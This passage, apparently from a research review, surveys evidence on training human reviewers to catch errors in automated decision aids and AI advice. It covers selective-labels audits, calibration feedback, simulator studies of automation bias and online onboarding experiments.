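Where assignment isn't random, an analyst might try to estimate the missing outcomes from those of applicants with similar records. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), this requires that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics carry the same risk, and that every type of applicant has some chance of either decision. Without such assumptions, the paper gives only a range of possible values, like the 44% to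 94% for the loan officer's override precision.

The first of these assumptions is doubtful when people review the decisions. Organisations use human reviewers partly because a person may notice something the recorded data leave out, such as an implausible explanation for a gap in employment. If officers notice such things and act on them, approved and refused applicants with identical records will differ in risk.

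### Random audits

The most direct way to get the missing outcomes is to lend to a random tenth of the refused applicants after the officers have recorded their decisions. If the bank refused 500 applicants, it makes 50 extra loans. Suppose 15 of them default, or 30%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%. The whole interval is above the break-even rate of one in six, so the refusals were justified as a group. At the profits and losses assumed earlier, the bank loses €40,000 on the 50 loans.

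*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies how to balance the losses from approving cases to learn their outcomes against the benefit to later decisions. In the simplest version, which ignores differences between individuals, the best policy is a threshold that becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. A lender who followed it would approve generously at first and more selectively later.

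Audits need fewer statistical assumptions than the other methods, but the bank must pick the cases at random and treat the extra loans like any others. If it lends smaller amounts to limit its losses, the loans become easier to repay, and the results are weak evidence of how the loans it actually refused would have turned out. Courts and child protection agencies can hardly reverse risky decisions at random. A benefits agency can run an audit more easily because the facts about a debt are already recorded somewhere. A second officer can obtain the missing payslips for a random sample of files, including those where the first officer cancelled the debt, without changing any decision in advance.

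### Panels where no outcome exists

Some questions have no observable outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose chance of recovery remains unknown because of how doctors treated them. It separates them from patients whose outcome is certain, for whom it uses ordinary measures of accuracy. For the patients with unknown outcomes, it relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened. It describes these guesses as imperfect but clinically meaningful, and doesn't claim to produce a single corrected set of answers.

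An organisation can do something similar by having a panel decide a sample of cases again. The members should work independently from the original file, without seeing the system's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. Otherwise, they may accept the same wrong recommendation that the reviewer did. Reporting the panel's results separately from those based on real outcomes, as the neurological study does, prevents readers from mistaking the panel's opinion for fact.

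Like any comparison with colleagues, a panel can't correct mistakes that its members share. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combined observed outcomes with decisions on which experts consistently agreed. In simulations that reproduced the pattern of missing outcomes at a child maltreatment hotline, this combination worked best in every case except the method's failure mode. The gain depends on whether agreement reflects expertise. If all the experts are too quick to suspect poor families, their agreement will add that bias to the answers treated as correct.

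### Learning from quick and clear outcomes

Weather forecasters are the standard example of experts whose probabilities can be trusted. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from American programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. The review *Calibration of Probabilities* (1981) also found forecasters quite well calibrated and noted that they typically had several years' experience assessing probabilities.

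Their calibration has limits. Bickel, Floehr and Kim describe an earlier analysis of about 169,000 rain forecasts that The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, issued for 42 places between 2004 and 2006. Forecasts for less than three days ahead were relatively well calibrated, but longer-range ones were less reliable, partly because of company policies such as avoiding a probability of 50%. Forecasters also draw on computer models, so their calibration is partly due to the models. None of this work compared forecasters who received feedback with others who didn't, so it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed.

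In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, and after each session gave them comprehensive feedback summarising their calibration. Participants never learned the correct answer to any question, but their calibration still improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

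Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later tested whether the improvement had lasted. Of the 24 people trained, 16 came back, between three months and a year after their last session. They answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants, and gave the probability that each answer was right. For comparison, the researchers tested untrained people and eight experts on probability judgement, themselves included. They dropped two people who had misread the instructions, which left these results:

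| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Experts (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy (percentage points) | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error (0 is perfect) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group was significantly better calibrated than the other two. The experts knew about overconfidence and had overcorrected, so all of them were underconfident. Reviewers who have only heard warnings about automation bias might overcorrect too.

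The trained group's advantage may be partly due to luck, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledged. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the test happened to be about as hard as the training. Training made no clear difference to sensitivity to difficulty, which measures how much people's confidence changes when questions get harder. A loan officer who learns to be well calibrated on ordinary applications could become poorly calibrated again when a recession makes applications harder to judge.

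The largest test took place in the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Each year, volunteers chose from a set of 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and could update their probabilities until the answer was known. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to less than an hour of training in base rates, averaging independent evidence, updating on new evidence and common biases.

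Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than the control group's in each of the four years. In the first year, the control group averaged 0.42 and the two trained groups 0.38 on the original Brier scale, where answering 50% every time scores 0.5. The analysis includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, which excludes some of those originally assigned. Even so, the effect is sizeable for such a short course.

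The effect came from instruction, however, because the control group could also see their scores and rank. Both groups improved during each year, but taking part in an earlier tournament did not by itself improve accuracy significantly. Outcome feedback may well have helped, but this experiment can't show by how much. It does suggest that feedback works better with some teaching about how to use it. Forecasters who said they had used comparison classes (the record of similar past events), one of the principles taught, did best. A loan officer would apply this principle by starting from the default rate of similar borrowers and then adjusting for the individual.

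Other groups have found similar results. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, researchers randomly assigned 125 Dutch medical interns to different feedback on 20 chest X-rays and then tested them on ten more. The match between confidence and accuracy, measured as R², was 0.05 without feedback, 0.12 for interns who learned whether they had been right, and 0.19 for those who also learned why. The researchers could not tell whether the interns had become better at judging their own confidence. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence, though this estimate comes from matching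 similar students, which is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

### Feedback in ordinary review work

A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out within two days whether it rained, and makes a similar forecast the next morning. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees gave 200 answers in a session. A loan officer who makes 50 overrides a year gets a single figure two years later, and it covers only half of the possible mistakes. Breast screening offers better conditions for learning than lending does, because later cancers can reveal what readers missed, but that follow-up also takes years.

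If a system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 decisions, then even with perfect records, most of the feedback a reviewer receives will be about cases where agreeing was correct. This may teach the reviewer to agree, and it gives them few chances to learn what the errors look like.

Outcomes may also depend on one another. Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) showed that people who receive no outcome feedback should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Loan defaults often aren't independent, because one factory closure can ruin many borrowers at once. If 20% of the loans that an officer rated at a 10% risk default in such a year, the officer may still have assessed them sensibly. Kadane and Lichtenstein even suggested that efforts to train people in calibration may be misplaced.

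A bank can shorten the wait for feedback by using an earlier signal than default, such as missed payments in the first six months. Loan officers then get feedback while they still remember the file, and on more loans, since missed payments are more common than defaults. But some borrowers miss a payment and recover, and others pay on time for a year before they default, so officers may get better at predicting early trouble without getting much better at predicting default.

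## Laboratory simulations: being warned of failures and experiencing them

People who review decisions at work rarely find out quickly that a system was wrong. In a simulator, the experimenter decides when the system fails, and participants see the consequences within minutes. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulator to compare two ways of preparing people for an automated aid's mistakes: warning them that mistakes will happen and letting them experience some. Their experiments are directly relevant to the EDPS's claim that exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias.

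### A spacecraft's life support and its diagnostic aid

The program, AutoCAMS, simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within their target ranges until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends what to do. The participant orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right. Participants also record a reading every minute and click on a symbol as soon as it appears. These side tasks compete with the main task for attention, much as other files do in a benefits office.

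The aid can fail by raising no alarm, which may lead to an omission error, or by naming the wrong fault, which may lead to a commission error. Participants can avoid both errors by checking tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings themselves.

The program hides these readings until a participant clicks on one, which then stays visible for ten seconds. Since the computer logs every click, the researchers could measure checking directly instead of asking people how careful they had been. Clicks per minute during quiet periods show whether someone is watching for faults that the aid might miss. For each alarm, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need to confirm the diagnosis, and scored the participant from 0 to 1 by the share of them he or she opened. The equivalent for the benefits officer is whether he or she opened the payslips before confirming the debt.

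### Training with false diagnoses and with missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) summarizes an early experiment in which the Berlin group warned all 24 participants that the aid might fail and exposed some of them to false diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only been warned. But they did not look at the readings any more often while the aid was reporting no fault, so the false diagnoses had apparently not made them warier of relying on its alarms.

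Bahner and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment, with missed alarms in training. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. On the first day, the students learned to find and repair faults without help. On the second, they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it might fail and told them to cross-check it. Ten faults occurred during this training. For one group, the aid handled all ten correctly. For the other, it missed two and diagnosed the other eight correctly. The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each of three 20-minute rounds the experimenter told them how well they had done, so they would learn of any fault that both they and the aid had missed.

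The test followed in the same session. It lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first unflagged fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second unflagged fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
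| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The figures for the first unflagged fault correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). By the second fault, the warned group had caught up. Bahner and colleagues attribute this to the first fault, which gave the warned group the experience their training lacked. The benefit of experiencing failures in training was therefore limited to one fault.

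Whether people catch up in this way depends on their finding out what they missed. In the simulator, an unnoticed fault eventually drives a reading far out of range, but an officer who confirms a false debt may never learn of the mistake. Where reviewers don't find out about their errors, the advantage of having experienced failures in training could last much longer than it did in the simulator.

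The practice with missed alarms had no measurable effect on how participants handled false diagnoses. During the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm what the aid told them, and about three quarters of each group then accepted the false diagnosis. They accepted it even though the aid had failed to raise an alarm for the fault immediately before, which most participants had noticed.

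This was reasonable, since every earlier diagnosis had been right. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable to be able to tell a system's reliable functions from its unreliable ones. It follows that exposure to errors protects against the kind of failure people have practised, so a training course needs examples of every kind. Officers who practise only on false debts may get no better at noticing underpaid claimants whom the software has not flagged.

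The evidence that the protection does not spread is weaker than the evidence that it exists. An experiment with 23 people could easily have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points in commission errors. Participants in each of these two experiments also practised with only one kind of failure, so comparing the results partly means comparing different groups of students. In a later experiment on a process-control simulator, 45 participants trained with an aid that was fully reliable, misdiagnosed faults or missed them, and a week later they encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed alarms showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave a false diagnosis, which supports the Berlin group's interpretation.

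It is less clear how the training worked. The experienced group clicked about a third more often during quiet periods, but people who caught the first unflagged fault had not clicked significantly more than people who missed it. The sample may have been too small to show a connection, or the students may have learned something that clicks do not measure, such as which readings tend to drift first.

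### Long runs of correct advice and a single early failure

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a self-reinforcing loop. Each correct recommendation raises a reviewer's trust, which leads the reviewer to check less, and checking less does no visible harm as long as the system keeps working. They expected experiencing a failure to lower trust much more than a correct recommendation raises it.

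To test this, they trained 88 engineering students on the same simulator. They again warned everyone that the aid was not perfect, but it made no mistakes during practice. In the next session, half the students received five correct diagnoses before a false one, and the other half received 20. The aid also gave 22 of the 44 students in each half a false diagnosis at the start of the session. This unannounced failure resembles a seeded case in live work more than a classroom example. The table shows how many students followed the false diagnosis at the end.

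| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| False diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure cut commission errors by about three quarters (p < 0.03). The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 11 errors in all. The 95% intervals for the error rate run from about 11% to 35% without the early failure and from about 1% to 15% with it.

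The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about reviewers who have used a system for a year, because even the longer session took only two hours. Counts of zero and two errors are also too small to show whether the protection was beginning to fade.

How much the students checked is a better indication of how long the effect lasted. In the longer session, those who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap persisted through all four half-hour blocks, and the group that checked more did not take significantly longer to decide.

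Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, according to *Misuse of automation* (2010), a conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same experiment. Participants kept checking at a high rate even as their trust returned. An agency that surveyed its officers about their trust in the system could therefore conclude that a training course had worn off when it was still affecting their conduct.

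### Opening the evidence without taking it in

A click shows that a participant opened a reading, but not that they understood it. In the experiment on missed alarms, about one in five of the people who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. The rest had not opened them all. People who accepted the false diagnosis had already checked less over the first nine faults, opening 49% of the necessary readings, compared with 89% for those who rejected it.

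Manzey and colleagues found more of these fully informed mistakes in another experiment, in which 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid. Eighteen students followed a false diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the others went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace.

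In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers looked into this by stopping the simulation right after the final decision and asking the students what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had followed the false diagnosis, six had not checked everything. Four had opened all the readings but could not report them correctly. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and this student could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 who had caught the error, just four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

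Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". The numbers are tiny, but the finding points to a weakness in monitoring reviewers through activity logs. A log can show that an officer opened the payslips before confirming a debt, and a course that insists on opening them may well increase how often the log shows this. To find out whether the officer read the payslips, the agency would have to ask what they showed, as the researchers did, and that would take time on every file.

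People also checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. In the experiment with three versions of the aid, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which required them to try out control actions as well as look up readings. Most of that decline came from the group whose aid carried out the repair itself once they confirmed it. This group also settled on a diagnosis faster, in about 21 seconds compared with 28 for the others. But it did not follow the false diagnosis significantly more often. Five of its 14 members did, compared with six and seven of 14 in the other two groups.

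### Wrong advice compared with no advice

A fourth group of 14 students in the same experiment worked without an aid. Thirteen of them correctly identified the fault that the aid misdiagnosed for the other groups. Only 24 of the 42 students with an aid did so, even though the researchers had explicitly warned them to check. The false diagnosis led many students into an error they would probably have avoided without the aid.

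The aid diagnosed the other 18 faults correctly. On those, students who used it were right almost 100% of the time, compared with 91% for students working alone. Over these 18 faults and the one the aid got wrong, students with the aid made about 0.4 errors each on average, and students without it made about 1.7. If people kept accepting wrong advice at the same rate, and all errors counted equally, the aid would do more harm than good only if it was wrong about more than one fault in five.

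Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared wrong advice with missing advice. Participants in a process-control simulation used an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then without warning gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group never had an aid. Losing the advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

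The Dutch data protection authority suggests that reviewers should occasionally decide cases without the algorithm. This may maintain their skills, but it gives them practice in the easier situation, where they receive no recommendation and so know that the decision is theirs. For the harder situation, where the recommendation is wrong, Wickens and colleagues think the aid should indicate when it is less confident. That could show a reviewer where to look more closely, although it would not help with errors that the system makes confidently.

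### The claim that training cannot prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the best-known verdict on this subject, is more pessimistic than the Berlin experiments. It concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". In its explanation, people become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, and simple practice does not cure this. Looking without seeing is consistent with that explanation, since a person can know exactly what to check and still lack the attention to take it in.

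The simulator studies give considerable support to what the review says about instructions. In the three experiments with detailed results, the Berlin researchers warned every participant, but many still failed. In one warned group, 80% overlooked the first unflagged fault, and between 20% and 74% of people without experience of false diagnoses followed the first one they received. None of these experiments included an unwarned group, so they show that many errors remain after a warning, but not whether the warning prevents any.

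Whether the claim holds for training depends on whether "prevented" means eliminated or only reduced. Error exposure did not eliminate automation bias, since 2 of 11 people who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked one, and 2 of 44 people who had seen a false diagnosis still followed the next. But it reduced the errors considerably in both cases. Two years after co-writing the review, Manzey wrote with colleagues that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure. A manager who cites the review as a reason not to train reviewers at all is reading too much into one sentence of its abstract, which is a much better argument against relying on a leaflet.

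### Students, short sessions and one simulator

These results come from engineering students, most of them men, who volunteered for a paid experiment. Manzey and colleagues think such students are fairly similar to the operators who use diagnostic aids in industry, but the students are less like benefits officers, who have quotas and answer to managers. All the Berlin findings also come from versions of a single simulator. Even on that simulator, the share of people who followed the first false diagnosis varied so much between experiments that only comparisons within an experiment are safe.

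The Berlin experiments tested people on the same day they were trained. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that habits of reliance normally develop over months and years, which a laboratory has to compress into a few hours. The experiment that tested people a week after training gives better evidence that the difference between kinds of training lasts, but a week is still short for a course that an employer might repeat once a year.

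Failures were also far more common than in most review work. The aid failed on three of 14 faults in one test, and the longest run of correct diagnoses was 20. Two hours in a simulator cannot show whether one memorable failure would keep a benefits officer alert through several hundred files.

The simulator also made errors unusually easy to prove. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, the readings proved it wrong, and participants could see them in a few clicks, so more checking gave them better evidence. When a file contains nothing so decisive, the same training might only make a reviewer more suspicious. Neither the missed-alarm experiment nor the one with 88 students reported how often people rejected correct diagnoses, so it is impossible to calculate d′ for the trained and untrained groups.

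## Online experiments: tutorials and practice before using AI advice

The Berlin students learned that their aid could fail, but nobody taught them which faults it was likely to get wrong. Many systems are weak on one recognisable type of case. A benefits agency's software might match incomes correctly for people with one employer but often fail for those who changed jobs during the year. An officer who knows this can check the payslips of the job-changers and accept most other recommendations quickly. This knowledge should raise sensitivity, whereas a general warning mostly moves the criterion.

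Computer scientists call short courses of this kind onboarding, and they test them mainly on people recruited through websites that pay for small online tasks. An early paper, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), describes tutorials built from the patterns a model used to tell deceptive texts from genuine ones. Participants found the tutorials useful but could not understand why the model treated certain words as signs of deception. Later researchers therefore looked for lessons that people could put into words.

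### Choosing examples that correct a reviewer's habits

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) bases its course on a simple model of how people decide whether to rely on a system. A reviewer starts with a habit, such as using the system's answer whenever they feel unsure. Each example they study then replaces that habit for similar cases. After seeing the system fail on one job-changer's file, for instance, the officer decides such files without it. If a new case resembles several examples, the reviewer weighs the lessons from all of them, giving the most weight to the most similar. If it resembles none, the reviewer falls back on habit.

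In this model, the best example to teach is the one that corrects a bad habit across the most cases:

saving = errors under the present habit − errors under the rule that the example teaches

Suppose 100 files come from people who changed jobs. The system is right on 60 of them, and officers working alone would be right on 85. If officers normally follow the system on these files, teaching them to decide for themselves prevents 25 errors. The lesson prevents none if they already ignore the system on these files, even though the system is just as inaccurate.

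The algorithm searches past cases with known answers for the example, and the range of similar cases around it, that together would prevent the most errors. It then recalculates the remaining errors as if the reviewer had learned this lesson, and picks the next example. A stricter version accepts a range only if every case in it calls for the same action. Mozannar and colleagues proved that this version achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction in errors, provided that people generalise as modelled.

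The algorithm works much better if it also has information about where the reviewers make mistakes. In a simulation with 30 examples, trained learners ended 6.4 percentage points short of the best achievable accuracy when the algorithm had this information and 13.5 points short when it did not. Learners who kept their original habits were 16.7 points short. An agency that has studied its software's errors but not its officers' would therefore lose about two thirds of the benefit.

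The course takes a participant through four steps for each example:

1. The participant decides the case, as in real work.
2. The screen shows the correct answer, the system's answer and which of the two parties should have decided.
3. The participant compares two further cases, one inside the rule's range and one at its edge, that call for opposite actions, and sees the words most typical of that range.
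4. The participant writes a sentence on when to rely on the system.

### What people learned from nine examples

Mozannar and colleagues tested the course on 150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. They could type an answer or press a button to let an AI system answer. The questions fell into 11 topics, such as music or soccer, and the system was simulated so that it was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

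The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to study nine examples chosen by the algorithm. Another 50 studied examples chosen by an older method, without the contrasting cases. The last 50 had no teaching, but unlike the other two groups, they could see the system's answer before deciding whether to use it. Everyone then answered 15 test questions, eight of which the system would get wrong. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

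| | Selected examples | Older method | No teaching, system's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people left to the system | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

Overall, the people taught with selected examples did about as well as those with no teaching. They were better at recognising questions they could answer themselves, but not at recognising questions the system could answer. The system scored 50.7 on the questions they handed over, little more than the 46.7 it would have scored on the whole test, so choosing those questions at random would have given much the same result.

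The group that did not take the course could also compare the system's answer with their own, so the experiment does not show what the course would add for reviewers who see a recommendation, as most do.

The researchers also read the lessons participants had written, without knowing their test scores. Half of the 50 people taught with selected examples had correctly identified the topics on which the system failed. Another 14 wrote about the wrong feature or drew the topic too broadly or narrowly, for example by writing that the system was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. With the older method, only 14 of 50 people found the right topics, so selecting the examples helped people learn (p = 0.02).

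The 25 people with accurate lessons scored 62.8 on the test, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. However, someone who reads carefully will probably do better at both the lessons and the questions, so the lessons may not explain the difference. Even those with accurate lessons, who could reread their notes during the test, scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the system, and many of them did not follow their own rules.

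Half the participants missed this pattern even though it was so simple. Real systems rarely fail in such a clear pattern. Mozannar and colleagues first examined one of the best models for this kind of question, but found only a few small areas where it tended to fail, so they built an artificial model.

### Rules written in plain sentences

Two years later, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the writing of the lessons in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They first recorded how people decided with and without the system. A program then represented each case as a point, with similar cases close together, and searched for regions where people's current reliance on the system led to the most errors. It could reject regions that were too small or too large, or in which too many cases called for different actions.

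A language model then described each region in a sentence, using cases from inside and outside it. The program looked for outside cases that fitted the sentence and inside cases that did not, and prompted the model to revise the sentence. For one set of road photographs, the first description mentioned a highway at night in various weather. After the program found a photograph of a busy city street at night that lay outside the region, the model added that the highway was nearly empty.

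During the course, participants decided one case from each region while seeing the system's output, and learned whether they and the system had been right. They then read the rule, saw how accurate people and the system were in that region, and browsed more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Everyone in the experiment, trained or not, first read a card listing the system's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of case.

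The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, another website for paid online studies, and tested the course on two tasks. In the first, four groups of 50 people judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. In the second, people answered multiple-choice questions with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to help them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

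| | Traffic lights | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with the system, no course | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Practice and feedback, without rules | 80.4 | not tested |
| Full course | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Rules on screen, no course | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Full course and rules on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |

On the traffic lights, the course raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the system without training (95% interval about 2 to 9 points, corrected p = 0.042). Trained participants were also more accurate than the system alone or people alone, which is unusual in research on AI advice. Trained participants took 5.9 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 for untrained participants.

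The evidence that the rules caused this gain is weaker. One group practised on examples from regions that an older method had found, and received feedback but no rules. This group scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the group with no course, and Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task alone does not explain their result. But the score was also not significantly worse than that of the group given the full course. The difference was 2.2 points (95% interval about −2 to +6), so practice with feedback may account for much of the improvement.

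The course made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, which left few questions where ignoring it would help. Its explanations also often included a statement that it could not settle on an answer, so people could tell without training when to be careful.

Displaying the rules without practice did not reliably help. Participants in this condition took no course, but whenever a case fell into one of the regions, the screen showed the rule and advised them to use or ignore the system. On the multiple-choice questions, their accuracy was 5 points lower than without the rules, and they took about 6 seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons). On the traffic lights, accuracy was about 4 points higher,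 which could also be due to chance. An agency should therefore not assume that listing known weaknesses on its officers' screens will replace a course.

### Tutorials on one's own ability

Knowing where a system fails helps only if reviewers also know how good they are themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether feedback could correct people's views of their own ability and so improve their reliance on AI advice. The analysis covered 249 participants recruited through Prolific. They answered difficult logic questions, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answers. The system was right on four of the six questions in each round.

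After the first round, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. Everyone then answered four more questions, two of which came with wrong advice. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, these questions served as a tutorial in which they saw the correct answer and, if they had chosen a different one, an explanation of why theirs was wrong. The other half received no feedback. A second round of six questions followed.

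Among tutored people who had misjudged their first-round score, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions out of six. The researchers then looked separately at those who had overrated themselves and those who had underrated themselves.

| | Overrated themselves (50 people) | Underrated themselves (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
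| Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice (relative AI reliance) | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial improved reliance among people who had overrated themselves and may have harmed those who had underrated themselves. The declines were statistically significant, but the improvements did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

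These changes may have little to do with the tutorial, though. Someone who expects three correct answers and gets five counts as underrating themselves, but part of that score is often luck, which is unlikely to recur in the next six questions. Similarly, people who scored worse than they expected were often unlucky. Even without a tutorial, the first group's scores would therefore tend to fall and the second group's to rise, and the two groups did end up close together in the second round, at 55% and 51%. The drop in self-assessment errors may also be partly due to chance, because the analysis left out everyone who had judged themselves correctly in the first round.

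The researchers suggest that learning their true score may have made the underraters feel superior to the system. If so, they should have agreed with its advice less often after the tutorial, but they agreed about as often after it (70% of the time) as before (68%).

The researchers assigned the tutorial at random, so comparing everyone who received it with everyone who did not avoids the problem of luck. That comparison showed no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second round. He and colleagues think the tutorial helped some participants and harmed others, and that these effects cancelled out. That is possible, but the result would look the same if the tutorial had done very little. This experiment does not give an employer good enough reason to split reviewers into overconfident and underconfident groups.

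### General lessons about machine learning

A third kind of course teaches how machine learning works in general. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) tested this approach on people without technical training. They concluded that tutorials in a suitable form "can help some people rely on ML models more appropriately" (quoted by He and colleagues).

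He and colleagues also describe a related experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which participants received a brief lesson on how a model's accuracy can differ from one kind of data to another. After the lesson, they relied less on a model when it was wrong about cases unlike its training data. A benefits officer could apply the same lesson when using software trained on salaried workers to assess a self-employed person's file.

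Such a lesson teaches reviewers which cases to doubt. But participants may also have rejected more correct advice, so lower over-reliance alone does not show that the lesson improves review. Physicians have since taken longer AI-literacy courses in randomised trials.

### Arguments for both answers

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answers and could build lessons from them. That becomes difficult when a system can answer questions that its reviewers cannot. Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can supervise such systems, and they have to account for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who has just read a confident recommendation may look mainly for reasons to agree.

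*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy applied during each decision rather than in a course beforehand. The researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific to answer four questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time. Before this conversation, a randomly chosen half read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer.

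When asked directly, GPT-3.5 was right on three of each participant's four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after consulting it, which was significantly worse than the model's 75%. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall (73% compared with 69% without the arguments). But it made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer, and they were more often right when that answer was wrong (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, so it needs confirmation. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, probably because they were more doubtful of a model that was usually right.

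All participants had also taken a tutorial (median 18 minutes) that included advice on how to question the model, such as asking for specific facts first. The experiment had no group without this tutorial, so it does not show whether the advice helped, but people who had received it still did worse than if they had accepted every answer. Questioning the model often seems to have helped participants catch its errors. In 40 of the 72 cases where they were right and the model's direct answer was wrong, they had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. In another 20, however, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation.

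Seven minutes per question may have been too short. In a second experiment, the researchers paid 106 British freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer written by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, a difference well within chance. Research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

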